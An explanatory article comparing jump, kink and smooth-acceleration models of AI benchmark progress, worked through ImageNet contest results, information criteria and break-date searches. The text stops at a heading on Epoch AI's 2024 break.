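# Comparing jump, kink and smooth-acceleration models of AI benchmark histories

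## What is being compared, and on what data?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers, which developers use to compare AI systems with each other and with those of the year before. The best scores, listed by date, form a history of progress at one skill. In some of these histories, scores improve much faster after a certain point. Progress may have leapt once and then returned to its old pace (a jump), moved to a faster pace and stayed there (a kink), or leapt and then continued at a faster pace (both). Or the pace may have been rising gradually all along, so that the apparent turning point is an accident of where the results happen to fall (smooth acceleration). These descriptions can fit the same past scores almost equally well and still lead to very different forecasts.

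### The ImageNet contest

The best-known case is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly image recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The programs then labelled a further 100,000 photographs (150,000 in the first year) without access to the correct labels. The organisers allowed five guesses per photograph because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

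| Year | Winning top-5 error (%) | Fall since the year before (percentage points) | Fall as a share of the previous error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 0.7 | 25 |

The first five errors come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest. The organisers' results pages agree with them and give more decimals. ImageNet lists the 2012 winner at 16.422 percent, and the corresponding entry in its *Results of ILSVRC2013* is 11.743 percent. ImageNet also lists the errors for 2015 (3.567 percent) and 2017 (2.251 percent). The 2016 value is the commonly quoted one. The organisers rounded it to 0.03, or 3 percent, in the chart of winners in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview*.

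These are the winners among teams that trained only on the photographs supplied. The 2016 figure comes from the organisers' chart, which very probably follows the same rule, since its values for 2012 (0.16) and 2013 (0.12) are the supplied-data scores. Some teams also submitted entries trained with outside data, and these did better in 2012 and 2013, with errors of 15.3 and 11.2 percent. The advantage later disappeared. The best outside-data entry had an error of 11.4 percent in 2014, against the winner's 6.7, and 2.71 percent in 2017, against 2.25. Mixing the two kinds of entry gives a fall of 10.5 points in 2012 instead of 9.4.

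The 2012 winner, a University of Toronto team called SuperVision, entered a deep convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual features from raw pixels through several layers of adjustable weights. Its rivals that year still fed hand-designed descriptions of shape and colour into simpler classifiers. The best of them had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. The whole of the 2012 improvement therefore came from one entry, which readers can't tell from the list of winners alone.

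The only two contest results from before 2012 are also the least comparable with the rest. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the years as comparable because the number of categories and the size of the training set stayed about the same. That is reasonable for a fall in the error rate from 28 percent to 7, but less so for the fall from 28.2 to 25.8 percent between the two early contests, which is the only evidence of the pace of progress before neural networks arrived. The classification data stayed the same from 2012 through the final contest in 2017 (ImageNet, 2017).

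### Lines, residuals and likelihood

A record series tracks the best score reached up to each date, which is a running maximum, or a running minimum if the score is an error. Each ImageNet winner beat every earlier winner, so the table above is already a record series. On other benchmarks most new systems set no record, and the analyst has to decide what to do with them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, by default keeps a model only if it scored strictly higher on release than every earlier model. The report also tries carrying the best score forward day by day and drawing straight lines between records, because a burst of releases adds points to the series and can look like faster progress when models are only coming out more often. A record series never gets worse, so one lucky result remains the record until another system beats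 it.

The next step is to draw a line through the series. The straight line through the first two ImageNet results, 28.2 and 25.8, falls by 2.4 points a year and so reaches 23.4 in 2012. The actual result was 16.4. The difference between a result and the line, here −7.0 points, is called a residual. The residual sum of squares, or RSS, is the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling, and gives one large residual more weight than several small ones with the same total size. Least squares fitting chooses the line with the smallest RSS.

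A parameter is a number that the fitting procedure is free to choose. A straight line has two, its level and its slope, so it can pass through any two results with an RSS of zero. The two contests before 2012 therefore determine a slope, but they cannot show how far results usually stray from it. Without that, nobody can tell how surprising a residual of −7.0 points is. The scatter that matters comes from when good ideas arrive and who enters them, and one interval between two contests is not enough to measure it. The choice of test photographs adds little to this scatter, since Russakovsky and colleagues put SuperVision's error between 16.0 and 16.8 percent with 99.9 percent confidence.

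Statisticians often use the likelihood instead of the RSS. The likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed data if a given shape with given parameter values were true. If the results scatter around the line in a bell curve of unknown width, a shape's highest possible likelihood is proportional to $\text{RSS}^{-n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of results. With the eight ImageNet results, a shape that halves the RSS makes the data $2^4 = 16$ times as probable. But an extra parameter can never raise the RSS and may lower it, so comparing shapes by likelihood alone favours the most flexible one.

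All of this can also be done on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal percentage changes, so the distance from 28 to 14 is the same as from 14 to 7. This suits an error rate because a falling straight line on the log scale never goes below zero, as one in percentage points eventually does. The log scale also changes which years stand out. The 2012 fall is by far the biggest in the table in percentage points, but the 2014 and 2015 falls were both bigger in percentage terms.

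### Four shapes, and what each would mean

At the end of 2012, an analyst working on the log scale could use the first three results to forecast the next three contests.

If 2012 was a jump, the error dropped once and then went back to falling at the old pace of about 8.5 percent a year. The forecast for 2013 is then 15.0 percent, with slow declines after that. At the old pace, the field would have needed about five years from 2011 to reach 16.4 percent. It took one, so the jump put the field about four years ahead, or just under three if the old pace is measured in percentage points. That lead is permanent but does not grow, so every later milestone also arrives about four years early. The causal explanation for a jump is a single change of method that brings its whole benefit at once, after which people make improvements at the same rate as before.

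A kink changes the slope without a gap in level. If the analyst places the break date, the time of the change, at the 2011 contest, the error falls by 36 percent in 2012 and in each later year, so the lead over the old trend widens every year. A kink needs a lasting cause, such as a method that keeps improving with more computing power or an inflow of researchers. ImageNet has some evidence of this sort, though none of it was available in 2012. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and most of them had switched to convolutional networks. The 2014 contest drew 36 teams with 123 entries.

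A model with both a jump and a kink fits one straight line to the years before the break and a separate line to the years after it, so both level and slope may change. This suits a new method that is better from the start and also has more room for improvement. Epoch AI describes "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, in this way. Our analyst cannot use this combined model because there is only one result after the break, which sets a level but cannot determine the new slope.

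The remaining possibility is a smooth curve that steepens with time. It has no break date and needs no special event. On this view, progress speeds up as budgets, computing power and the number of researchers grow, and another team would soon have produced a similar result if SuperVision had not competed. The runner-up's 26.2 percent error rate counts against this view, since the other teams in 2012 were not on a steepening curve, but it does not refute it. A smooth curve describes the average course of the record over years, and a year's delay would hardly show.

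The table below has the forecasts, with a quadratic (the simplest steepening curve) as the smooth shape.

| Shape, fitted to 2010–2012 on the log scale | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2012 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Kink at 2011 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual winner | 11.7 | 6.7 | 3.57 |

All three shapes pass exactly through the three results, so the data up to 2012 can't distinguish between them, but their predictions for 2015 differ by a factor of more than 25. The kink predicted 2015 best. I would not rely on that, because its slope is based on a single year's fall and its break date was an assumption. A break halfway between the 2011 and 2012 contests would fit the three results just as well and imply a much steeper decline.

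### The two series now in dispute

No more ImageNet results are coming. Most of the argument now is about two measures of general AI ability.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A single benchmark is informative only for a short time, because weak systems all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore combines about 40 benchmarks statistically. Each AI model gets one number for its capability $C$, each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $s$, and an S-shaped curve, in its simplest form $1/(1+e^{-s(C-D)})$, links them to the expected score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 percent. Epoch AI fits these numbers to the observed scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5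 at 150. The obvious weakness is the assumption that one number can sum up a model. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including developers' habit of tuning models to them. The older scores are also imprecise. In a table with scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the whole rise of the record from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Although the table covers well over a hundred models, only about a dozen from GPT-4 onwards set a record.

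The other measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Models usually do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. Unlike an error rate or a test score, the time horizon has no built-in ceiling, though in practice it can only be measured as far as the tasks in the test set reach. Epoch AI fits its curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and an upward kink means the doubling time has become shorter. Epoch AI reports a speed-up during 2024 in both series.

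## How is each shape written and fitted?

All the shapes build on the straight line

$$y = a + bt$$

Here $y$ is the score or its logarithm, $t$ is the number of years since the first result, $a$ is the starting level and $b$ is the slope (the change in $y$ per year). For an error rate, progress means a negative $b$. In natural logarithms, the first two ImageNet results give $a = \ln 28.2 = 3.339$ and $b = \ln(25.8/28.2) = -0.089$, which is the old pace, a fall of about 8.5 percent a year.

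A jump adds a constant from the break date onwards:

$$y = a + bt + cD$$

$D$ equals 0 before the break and 1 after it, and $c$ is the size of the jump. The slope is $b$ on both sides, so the two lines are parallel.

A kink adds a term that is zero at the break date $\tau$ and grows from there:

$$y = a + bt + d\,(t-\tau)_+$$

The plus sign means "positive part", so $(t-\tau)_+$ is $t-\tau$ after the break and zero before it. The slope changes from $b$ to $b+d$ at $\tau$, where the two lines meet.

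The jump and kink model has both terms:

$$y = a + bt + cD + d\,(t-\tau)_+$$

This puts the two lines described earlier into one equation. Epoch AI's version sorts results by type of system instead of by date, with one line for reasoning models and another for all others. A conventional model released after the first reasoning model still belongs to the second line, and there is no break date to search for.

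Smooth acceleration can be written in several ways. The quadratic, $y = a + bt + qt^2$, has a slope of $b + 2qt$, which changes by the same amount every year. In the exponential, $y = a + g\,e^{kt}$, the slope grows by a fixed percentage each year. The hyperbola, $y = a + h/(t^* - t)$, steepens even faster and reaches infinity at the date $t^*$, so it can only describe progress for a limited time. Epoch AI fits all three, along with a power law and a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, and it allows these curves to bend only upwards. Each name describes the curve on the scale used for fitting, so an exponential fitted to the logarithm of METR's time horizon is a double exponential in the horizon itself, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

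None of these has a ceiling. The logistic curve does:

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

$L$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the date at which the curve is halfway to it, and $k$ sets how steep it is. Well before $m$ the logistic is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Its slope peaks at $kL/4$ at the midpoint and then declines, so a test with a maximum score can show acceleration followed by slowdown while the underlying pace stays constant. (In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 percent is a straight line.)

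### Which models contain which

One model contains another if fixing some of the first model's parameters gives the second. Nearly all the models here contain the straight line, though the exponential and the hyperbola contain it only as a limit.

| Shape | Parameters, without the break date | How it reduces to a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | – |
| Jump | 3 | $c = 0$ |
| Kink | 3 | $d = 0$ |
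| Jump and kink | 4 | $c = d = 0$ |
| Quadratic | 3 | $q = 0$ |
| Exponential | 3 | $k$ shrinks towards zero while $gk$ stays fixed |
| Hyperbola | 3 | $t^*$ recedes into the future while $h/t^{*2}$ stays fixed |
| Logistic | 3, or 2 with a known ceiling | Exactly in log-odds, if the ceiling is 100 percent; otherwise only near the midpoint |

The jump and kink model also contains the pure jump (set $d$ to zero) and the pure kink (set $c$ to zero).

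When one model contains another and there is no break date to find, a simple test can compare them. Fitted to the logarithms of all eight ImageNet errors, the line has an RSS of 0.1454 and the quadratic 0.1431, so the extra term removes 0.0023. The quadratic has three parameters, which leaves five degrees of freedom and an RSS of 0.0286 for each. The ratio of 0.0023 to 0.0286 is 0.08. If the true trend were straight and the errors independent, chance alone would give a bigger ratio about four times in five. On a log scale, the ImageNet record as a whole has almost no smooth curvature.

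Such a test can't choose between a kink and a quadratic, because neither is a special case of the other. Setting $d$ to zero turns a kink into a line, and setting $q$ to zero does the same to a parabola, but no value of either coefficient turns a kink into a parabola or a parabola into a kink. The two families share only the straight line, so showing that a kink beats the line shows only that the line is inadequate, and a quadratic may beat it too. Putting both terms into one equation and testing each in turn doesn't settle the choice either. Each term may prove unnecessary when the other is present, because either can fit the same bend, or both may be needed, in which case neither simple shape is right.

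Searching for the break date also complicates the comparison, even when one model contains the other. If $d$ is zero, every value of $\tau$ gives the same straight line, so there is no true break date to find. The search will still return the date at which chance variation looks most like a kink, and the ordinary test does not correct for the other dates tried. The usual information criteria need adjusting for the same reason.

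### Searching for the break date

Once the analyst fixes the date $\tau$, least squares gives the other parameters in a single calculation, since the equation is a weighted sum of the known quantities 1, $t$, $D$ and $(t-\tau)_+$. Finding $\tau$ is harder because the RSS can fall, rise and fall again as $\tau changes$, so a procedure that only accepts a lower RSS at each step may stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. The safe method for a short record is a grid search, which fits the model at each candidate date and keeps the date with the lowest RSS.

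*Improved identification of breakpoints in continuous piecewise regression* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the midpoints between neighbouring results as candidate breakpoints. It also requires each segment to have enough results to determine its curve, which for a straight line means two. For the logarithms of the eight ImageNet errors, these rules leave five possible breakpoints. The table gives the RSS for each, compared with 0.145 for a straight line without a break.

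| Break between | Jump | Kink | Jump and kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 and 2012 | 0.143 | **0.106** | 0.090 |
| 2012 and 2013 | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| 2013 and 2014 | **0.076** | 0.142 | 0.072 |
| 2014 and 2015 | 0.092 | 0.142 | **0.062** |
| 2015 and 2016 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The three models fit best with breaks at three different dates, and only the kink falls in the gap between contests in which SuperVision arrived. The best-fitting jump comes two years later, with a drop of 32 percent between the 2013 and 2014 contests. The best-fitting combined model has a drop in 2015 followed by *slower* progress.

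A jump placed at 2012 is fitted as a rise in error of about 7 percent, even though the error fell that year. This happens because the jump model has the same slope on both sides of the break. Six of the eight results lie after the break, so they largely determine that slope, which is a fall of 34 percent a year. The 36 percent fall in 2012 is therefore close to the trend, and the misfit appears in 2011, when the error fell by only 9 percent. The result is not evidence that SuperVision's entry was unimportant. It also depends on the log scale, since the same fit in percentage points gives a drop of 8.4 points in 2012.

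The kink column has two local minima. A search that starts in the middle of the record and moves only to lower values could go left to 0.106, where progress speeds up, or right to 0.128, where it slows down. Kim and colleagues designed their method for long records with several breaks. It moves each break one candidate left or right if that improves the fit, and they point out that such a search can settle on a local minimum. With one break and eight results, there is no reason not to try every position.

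Moving a jump within the gap between two contests does not change the fit, because $D$ takes the same values at every contest. Moving a kink can change the fit. For example, the RSS rises from 0.092 with the kink at the 2011 contest to 0.106 at the midpoint and 0.117 at the 2012 contest. The grid of candidate kink dates should therefore be finer than the spacing between contests. However, with the kink at 2011, the model fits the 2010 result exactly, whatever its value, and the RSS is that of a straight line through the other seven results. A kink anywhere between the first two contests gives the same fit, as does an upward jump between them. This is why analysts usually keep break dates away from the ends of a record.

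More results would sharpen the estimated date of a jump faster than its estimated size. Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014), in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, studied step functions, which are flat between jumps. With $n$ results, the error in an estimated level shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the error in an estimated jump date in proportion to $1/n$. Four times as many results over the same period would therefore halve the error in the level and quarter the error in the date. However, the theorem is about large samples, and eight yearly results are far too few to count as one.

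### What the continuity constraint does

Two separate lines have four parameters, and requiring them to meet at $\tau$ removes one. Kim and colleagues write this requirement as an explicit constraint on the least squares problem, while the $(t-\tau)_+$ term enforces it automatically. Either way, the results on one side of the break affect the fitted slope on the other.

Requiring the two lines to meet has a large effect on the ImageNet fit. With the break midway between the 2011 and 2012 contests, two separate lines show the error falling by 8.5 percent a year before the break and 34 percent a year after it. When the lines have to meet, the later rate hardly changes, at 35 percent, but the earlier rate rises to 21 percent, even though the data are the same. This happens because the later line, extended back to the break, lies below the error rates from the first two contests, so the earlier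 line has to fall more steeply to meet it.

If the real change included a jump, a kink model spreads it over the two slopes because the lines must meet, so the reported "old pace" may be well above anything the old systems achieved. If the lines are fitted separately, the size of the jump depends on the date at which the analyst measures it. In the same ImageNet fit, the two lines are 6 percent apart at the 2011 contest and 32 percent apart at the 2012 contest. The lines cross in late 2010 if extended backwards, so this "jump and kink" is very nearly a kink with an early break date. A report of a one-off gain plus a faster trend should state the date at which the gain applies.

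### Turning a jump into years

A jump in log error or index points means little to most readers. Dividing it by the old slope turns it into time:

$$\text{years gained} = \frac{c}{b}$$

For the first three ImageNet results, $c$ is −0.364, the difference between $\ln 16.4$ and the value the old line predicts for 2012. Dividing $c$ by the old line's slope of −0.089 per year gives the lead of about four years mentioned earlier.

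The weakness of this measure is that it divides by the earlier pace of progress, so when that pace is slow, even a small improvement can look like many years of progress. With the same 2011 and 2012 results, the 2012 jump would equal almost eight years of progress if the earlier pace had been 5 percent a year instead of 8.5, and less than two if it had been 15 percent. The 2014 jump selected by the grid search is about as large as the 2012 one, at 32 percent, but it equals only 1.2 years because the slope in that fit is much steeper.

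With a kink the lead is $d(t-\tau)/b$, and with both terms it is $[c + d(t-\tau)]/b$. Both leads depend on $t$, so a statement that a new method put the field "three years ahead" is complete only if the slope did not change.

### Perron and the dated break

This way of classifying breaks comes from economics. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) examined whether shocks to an economy fade or last. If output fluctuates around a steady trend, it returns to that trend after a recession. If it instead follows a random walk with drift (which economists call a unit root), each year adds the average growth plus a random amount that has a permanent effect. The standard tests favoured the random walk, but Perron showed that they would do so even if output did return to its trend, provided the trend itself had broken once.

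He then allowed for a break at a known date. For 14 long-run American series he used a sudden change of level at the 1929 crash, and the test now rejected the random walk for 11 of them. For quarterly output after the Second World War he used a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock, and the test again rejected the random walk. In *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) called the level shift a "crash", the slope change "changing growth" and the combination "mixed change". Their equations have the same switch and positive-part term as those above, and they too treat the first two models as special cases of the third.

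Perron's method requires the analyst to choose the break date without looking at the data, and critics attacked this requirement. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to his treating the crash and the oil shock as events from outside the series. Economists knew about 1929 because output had collapsed. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues call the known date the method's most controversial assumption and accept that Perron's tables of critical values no longer apply once the analyst searches the data for the date. They recommend using historical facts to choose the date but warn that it will probably be imprecise.

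Fixing a break at 2012 has the same problem as fixing one at 1929. People remember that year's ImageNet contest because of its result, so an analyst who puts the break there has already used the data to choose the date. The arrival of reasoning models is a somewhat better choice, since a developer announces a new type of system whether or not it sets a record. But someone still chose that change over others from the same months after seeing the scores.

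The random walk is also a serious alternative for benchmark records. New methods don't usually get lost, so next year's entrants start from this year's winner, and a lucky year improves all the later results. It therefore makes sense to examine the yearly changes. The logarithm of the ImageNet error fell by 0.36 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In 2012 it fell by 0.45, which is less than half a standard deviation more than the average. Because that average includes the fast years that came later, we can't use it to tell whether 2012 was surprising at the time. But if every year's gain is permanent, we don't need a special event in 2012 to explain the full record.

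The date given for a break depends on convention. *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, from the manual for the statistics program EViews, uses the first date of the new regime, while Perron uses the last date of the old one. The same break is therefore dated 1929 in EViews and 1928 under Perron's convention. With yearly contests, "a break in 2011" and "a break in 2012" may be the same claim.

### Gradual transitions and the gap between results

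A real change of method need not happen overnight. Perron already had two versions of each break, one in which the full effect arrives at once and one in which it builds up in the same way as the effect of any ordinary shock. Smooth-transition models make the speed a parameter. They replace the switch $D$ with a curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$y = a + bt + c\,G(t), \qquad G(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)}}$$

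The date $\tau$ is now the midpoint of the change and $\gamma$ is its steepness. The curve takes $4.4/\gamma$ years to go from 10 percent of the full effect to 90 percent. With $\gamma = 1$ this is over four years, and the change looks like a period of faster progress that later ends. With $\gamma = 10$ it is a little over five months. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, $G$ becomes the switch $D$ and the model becomes a jump. When $\gamma$ is near zero, $G$ stays close to one half throughout and only the straight line remains. Multiplying $c + d(t-\tau)$ by $G$ gives a gradual version of the jump and kink model.

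Yearly results are rarely enough to estimate $\gamma$, which measures how sudden the change was. If the midpoint is halfway between the 2011 and 2012 contests, with $c = -0.364$ as before, a five-month transition ($\gamma = 10$) is 99.3 percent complete by the 2012 contest. The error would then be about 0.04 percentage points higher than after an instantaneous jump, but the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs alone is 0.4 points either way. Every steepness from 10 upwards fits equally well, so an analyst can report only a lower limit.

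Kaddoura (2026), in *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models*, studies panel data, which follow many units, such as countries, over the same years. In the model, the strength of a relationship, for instance between public debt and growth, can change over time along straight segments that always meet, so it can kink but not jump. Two kinks in a row can still reproduce any jump exactly at the observed dates. Suppose the true value is flat, moves by $\alpha$ between two neighbouring dates and is flat again. A path with slope zero up to the first date, slope $\alpha$ between the two and slope zero afterwards passes through the same values. Because there are no observations between the two dates, no method can tell a jump from a steep continuous change.

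The same argument applies to a record that was already improving, where the slopes are $b$, $b + c$ and $b$, with time measured in sampling intervals. For the first three ImageNet results, a jump of −0.364 between contests gives the same data as a year in which log error fell by 0.453 instead of 0.089, followed by a return to the old pace. The two accounts also give the same forecasts, so they differ only in what happened within that year.

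Kaddoura detects kinks through second differences, meaning the change in $y$ over one interval minus the change over the interval before. On a straight line, all second differences are zero. A kink at an observed date produces one nonzero value, while a jump produces two of equal size and opposite sign, because the pace rises for one interval and then drops back. The ImageNet second difference centred on 2011 is −0.364. A jump would have given +0.364 a year later, and a kink at 2011 would have given zero. The actual value was +0.115, which is nearer to the kink prediction. The second difference centred on 2015 was +0.452, larger in magnitude than both, although nobody places a break in that year.

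## What do information criteria say with so few points?

An extra parameter never raises the RSS, so information criteria add a penalty for each one. They can also compare models when neither is a special case of the other, such as a kink and a quadratic, which the simple test used earlier on the line and the quadratic can't do. Epoch AI's argument for a speed-up in 2024 relies largely on such a comparison.

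### AIC, AICc and BIC

The three criteria in common use start from the same quantity, minus twice the logarithm of the highest likelihood. For bell-curve noise of unknown width this equals $n \ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant that is the same for every shape and so drops out of comparisons:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

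Here $k$ is the number of parameters estimated from the data, including the width of the noise, so a straight line has $k = 3$. Lower scores are better (some statisticians reverse the signs and look for the highest).

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares models by how well they should predict new data. Suppose an analyst fits a curve to eight results, then gets eight new ones with the same underlying trend but different random noise. The curve will fit the new results less well because it has partly fitted the noise in the old ones. In large samples, the fitted log-likelihood overstates the fit to new data by about $k$, the number of parameters, and the $2k$ term in AIC corrects for this. The shape with the lowest AIC should predict new data best, but it need not be the true shape.

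AICc has the same aim but corrects for small samples, where the overstatement is worse. The correction is exact for least squares fits with bell-curve noise if the true shape is a special case of the fitted one. With 100 results, it adds 0.25 to the score of a straight line. With eight results, it adds 6 to the line, 13.3 to a shape with $k = 4$ and 30 to a shape with $k = 5$.

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the probability of the data under a shape, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. With $n$ results, the data usually confine a parameter to a range proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The rest of the plausible range fits badly and lowers the average, so BIC includes a penalty of $\ln n$ per parameter. If the true shape is among the candidates, BIC will nearly always select it once there are enough data.

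These aims can lead to different choices even with plenty of data. Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu (2026), in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, modelled a yearly measure of Atlantic cod liver size from 1859 to 2012 and asked how many past years help to explain the current one. AIC was better by 0.2 with two years, and BIC was better by 2.7 with one. A second year may improve predictions a little without being clearly part of the true process.

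A difference $\Delta$ between two scores becomes an evidence ratio through

$$\text{evidence ratio} = e^{\Delta/2}$$

The difference between two models' scores converts to a ratio through exp(difference/2), so a difference of 2 gives a ratio of about 2.7 and a difference of 6 gives about 20. With BIC, the ratio approximates the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one shape than under the other. With AIC or AICc, it measures relative support for the shapes as predictive models, not the odds that a shape is true.

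The approximation behind BIC is poor for short records because the terms it omits can be as large as the penalty it includes. Grønneberg and colleagues derive BIC step by step and show which terms are left out. Including one of them would replace $\ln n$ with $\ln(n/2\pi)$. This hardly matters with thousands of results, but with eight it reduces the penalty per parameter from 2.08 to 0.24. Another omitted term depends on how wide a range of parameter values the analyst considered plausible beforehand, and it can shift the score in the opposite direction.

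### The eight ImageNet results

The table applies the three criteria to the logarithm of the winning error, with any break placed between the 2011 and 2012 contests. It counts the noise as a parameter but treats the break date as known. A kink's fit depends on where in that interval it falls, so the table includes two kink models.

| Shape | RSS | $k$ | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
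| Line | 0.145 | 3 | −26.1 | −25.8 | **−20.1** |
| Kink at the 2011 contest | 0.092 | 4 | **−27.7** | **−27.4** | −14.4 |
| Kink midway between the contests | 0.106 | 4 | −26.6 | −26.3 | −13.3 |
| Jump and kink | 0.090 | 5 | −25.9 | −25.5 | +4.1 |
| Jump | 0.143 | 4 | −24.2 | −23.9 | −10.9 |
| Quadratic | 0.143 | 4 | −24.2 | −23.9 | −10.9 |

AIC and BIC rank the models in the same order because, with 8 points, their penalties per parameter are nearly equal (2 for AIC and ln 8, or about 2.08, for BIC). Both rank the kink at 2011 first, and its evidence ratio over the line is about 2.2 by BIC. AICc ranks the line first, with an evidence ratio of about 17 over the same kink.

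For a record this short, AICc deserves more weight than AIC, because AIC assumes many more results than parameters. The line has a low score because eight results are too few to estimate a change of slope well enough to improve prediction, so the score doesn't mean that progress on ImageNet was steady. The jump and kink model is the extreme case, because it uses two of its four coefficients to fit the line before the break, where there are only two results.

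The kink's lead on BIC is also fragile. A kink at the 2011 contest beats the line only because it fits the 2010 result exactly, and the 2010 contest had a somewhat different set of categories. Moving the kink midway between the two contests lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 1.3. If the kink's date counts as another parameter, the BIC of the kink at 2011 rises to −25.3, slightly worse than the line's −25.8.

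A model with a jump in 2012, which is how most people picture the effect of that year's contest, does badly on every criterion. The fitted jump also has the wrong sign (+0.07), as it did in the earlier search for the break date. The criteria score the fit as a whole, so an analyst who reads only the scores will not notice that the sign is wrong.

### What an unknown break date costs

Few analysts know the break date in advance, so most try every date and keep the one that fits best. Adding one to $k$ to account for this search is correct for a kink but not for a jump.

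The reason is that the likelihood responds differently to moving a kink than to moving a jump. A small change in a kink's date changes the fitted curve only slightly, because the two lines meet there. In a large sample, errors in the estimated date therefore follow a bell curve, as they do for any other parameter. Moving a jump past a result switches that result from one line to the other, which raises or lowers the log-likelihood by a random amount. As the date moves away from the true break, the log-likelihood therefore follows a random walk with a downward drift. The search picks the highest point of this walk, which is usually a little way from the true date, where the noise happens to look like part of the jump.

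*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) works out how estimating the date of a change affects AIC. An ordinary parameter inflates the fitted log-likelihood by one unit, but an estimated jump date inflates it by three, so its AIC penalty should be 6 instead of 2. The penalty for a kink date stays at 2, even though the slope changes suddenly. In simulations with 100 results and one jump between two sloping lines, the true total inflation was between 7.4 and 7.8 units, compared with 7 under the corrected formula and 5 under the usual count. For a kink, it was between 4.1 and 4.4, against a predicted 4.

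BIC also needs a correction, which Grønneberg and colleagues derived for step functions. The date of a jump can be estimated to within a range proportional to $1/n$, much narrower than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. A smaller share of the plausible dates therefore fits well, and the penalty for the date doubles from $\ln n$ to $2\ln n$. The total penalty for a step function with one jump is $5\ln n$, made up of $\ln n$ for each of the two levels, $\ln n$ for the noise and $2\ln n$ for the date.

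These corrections change the result for ImageNet. The table below shows each shape fitted at its best date anywhere in the record. It extends the BIC correction from flat steps to sloping lines, which seems reasonable because the date is just as sharply determined with sloping lines.

| Shape at its best date | RSS | AIC, date counted once | AIC, corrected | BIC, date counted once | BIC, corrected |
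|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.145 | −26.1 | **−26.1** | −25.8 | **−25.8** |
| Kink at 2011 | 0.092 | −25.7 | −25.7 | −25.3 | −25.3 |
| Jump between 2013 and 2014 | 0.076 | **−27.3** | −23.3 | **−26.9** | −24.8 |
| Jump and kink between 2014 and 2015 | 0.062 | −26.9 | −22.9 | −26.4 | −24.4 |

With the usual parameter count, both AIC and BIC favor a jump between the 2013 and 2014 contests. With the corrected penalties, the straight line scores best on both, though it leads the kink by less than half a point. The evidence for a 2014 jump came from searching for the date without fully penalizing that search.

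Both corrections rest on large-sample theory, so with eight results the corrected scores are rough. The corrections also assume that a break exists and only its date is unknown, so the penalty is not exact when comparing a break model with a straight line.

Nakajima and Ninomiya's simulations also suggest roughly how many results it takes to find a kink. In one set, the true curve was flat for the first half of the record and then rose by 1.75 standard deviations of the noise. With 100 results, BIC missed the kink in 62 percent of runs and AIC in 20 percent, and the models AIC chose were closer to the truth on average. When the curve rose by only 1.25 standard deviations, AIC found exactly one kink in about half the runs and BIC in 16 percent. BIC's choices were still slightly closer to the truth, because estimating such a faint kink badly does more harm than leaving it out. With a clear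 kink and 300 results, AIC added at least one kink too many in about 17 percent of runs.

The choice between a jump and a kink also matters outside AI. When Nakajima and Ninomiya applied their criterion to British counts of new COVID-19 infections, they concluded that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not exist, because a continuous curve with kinks described those periods well enough.

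### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

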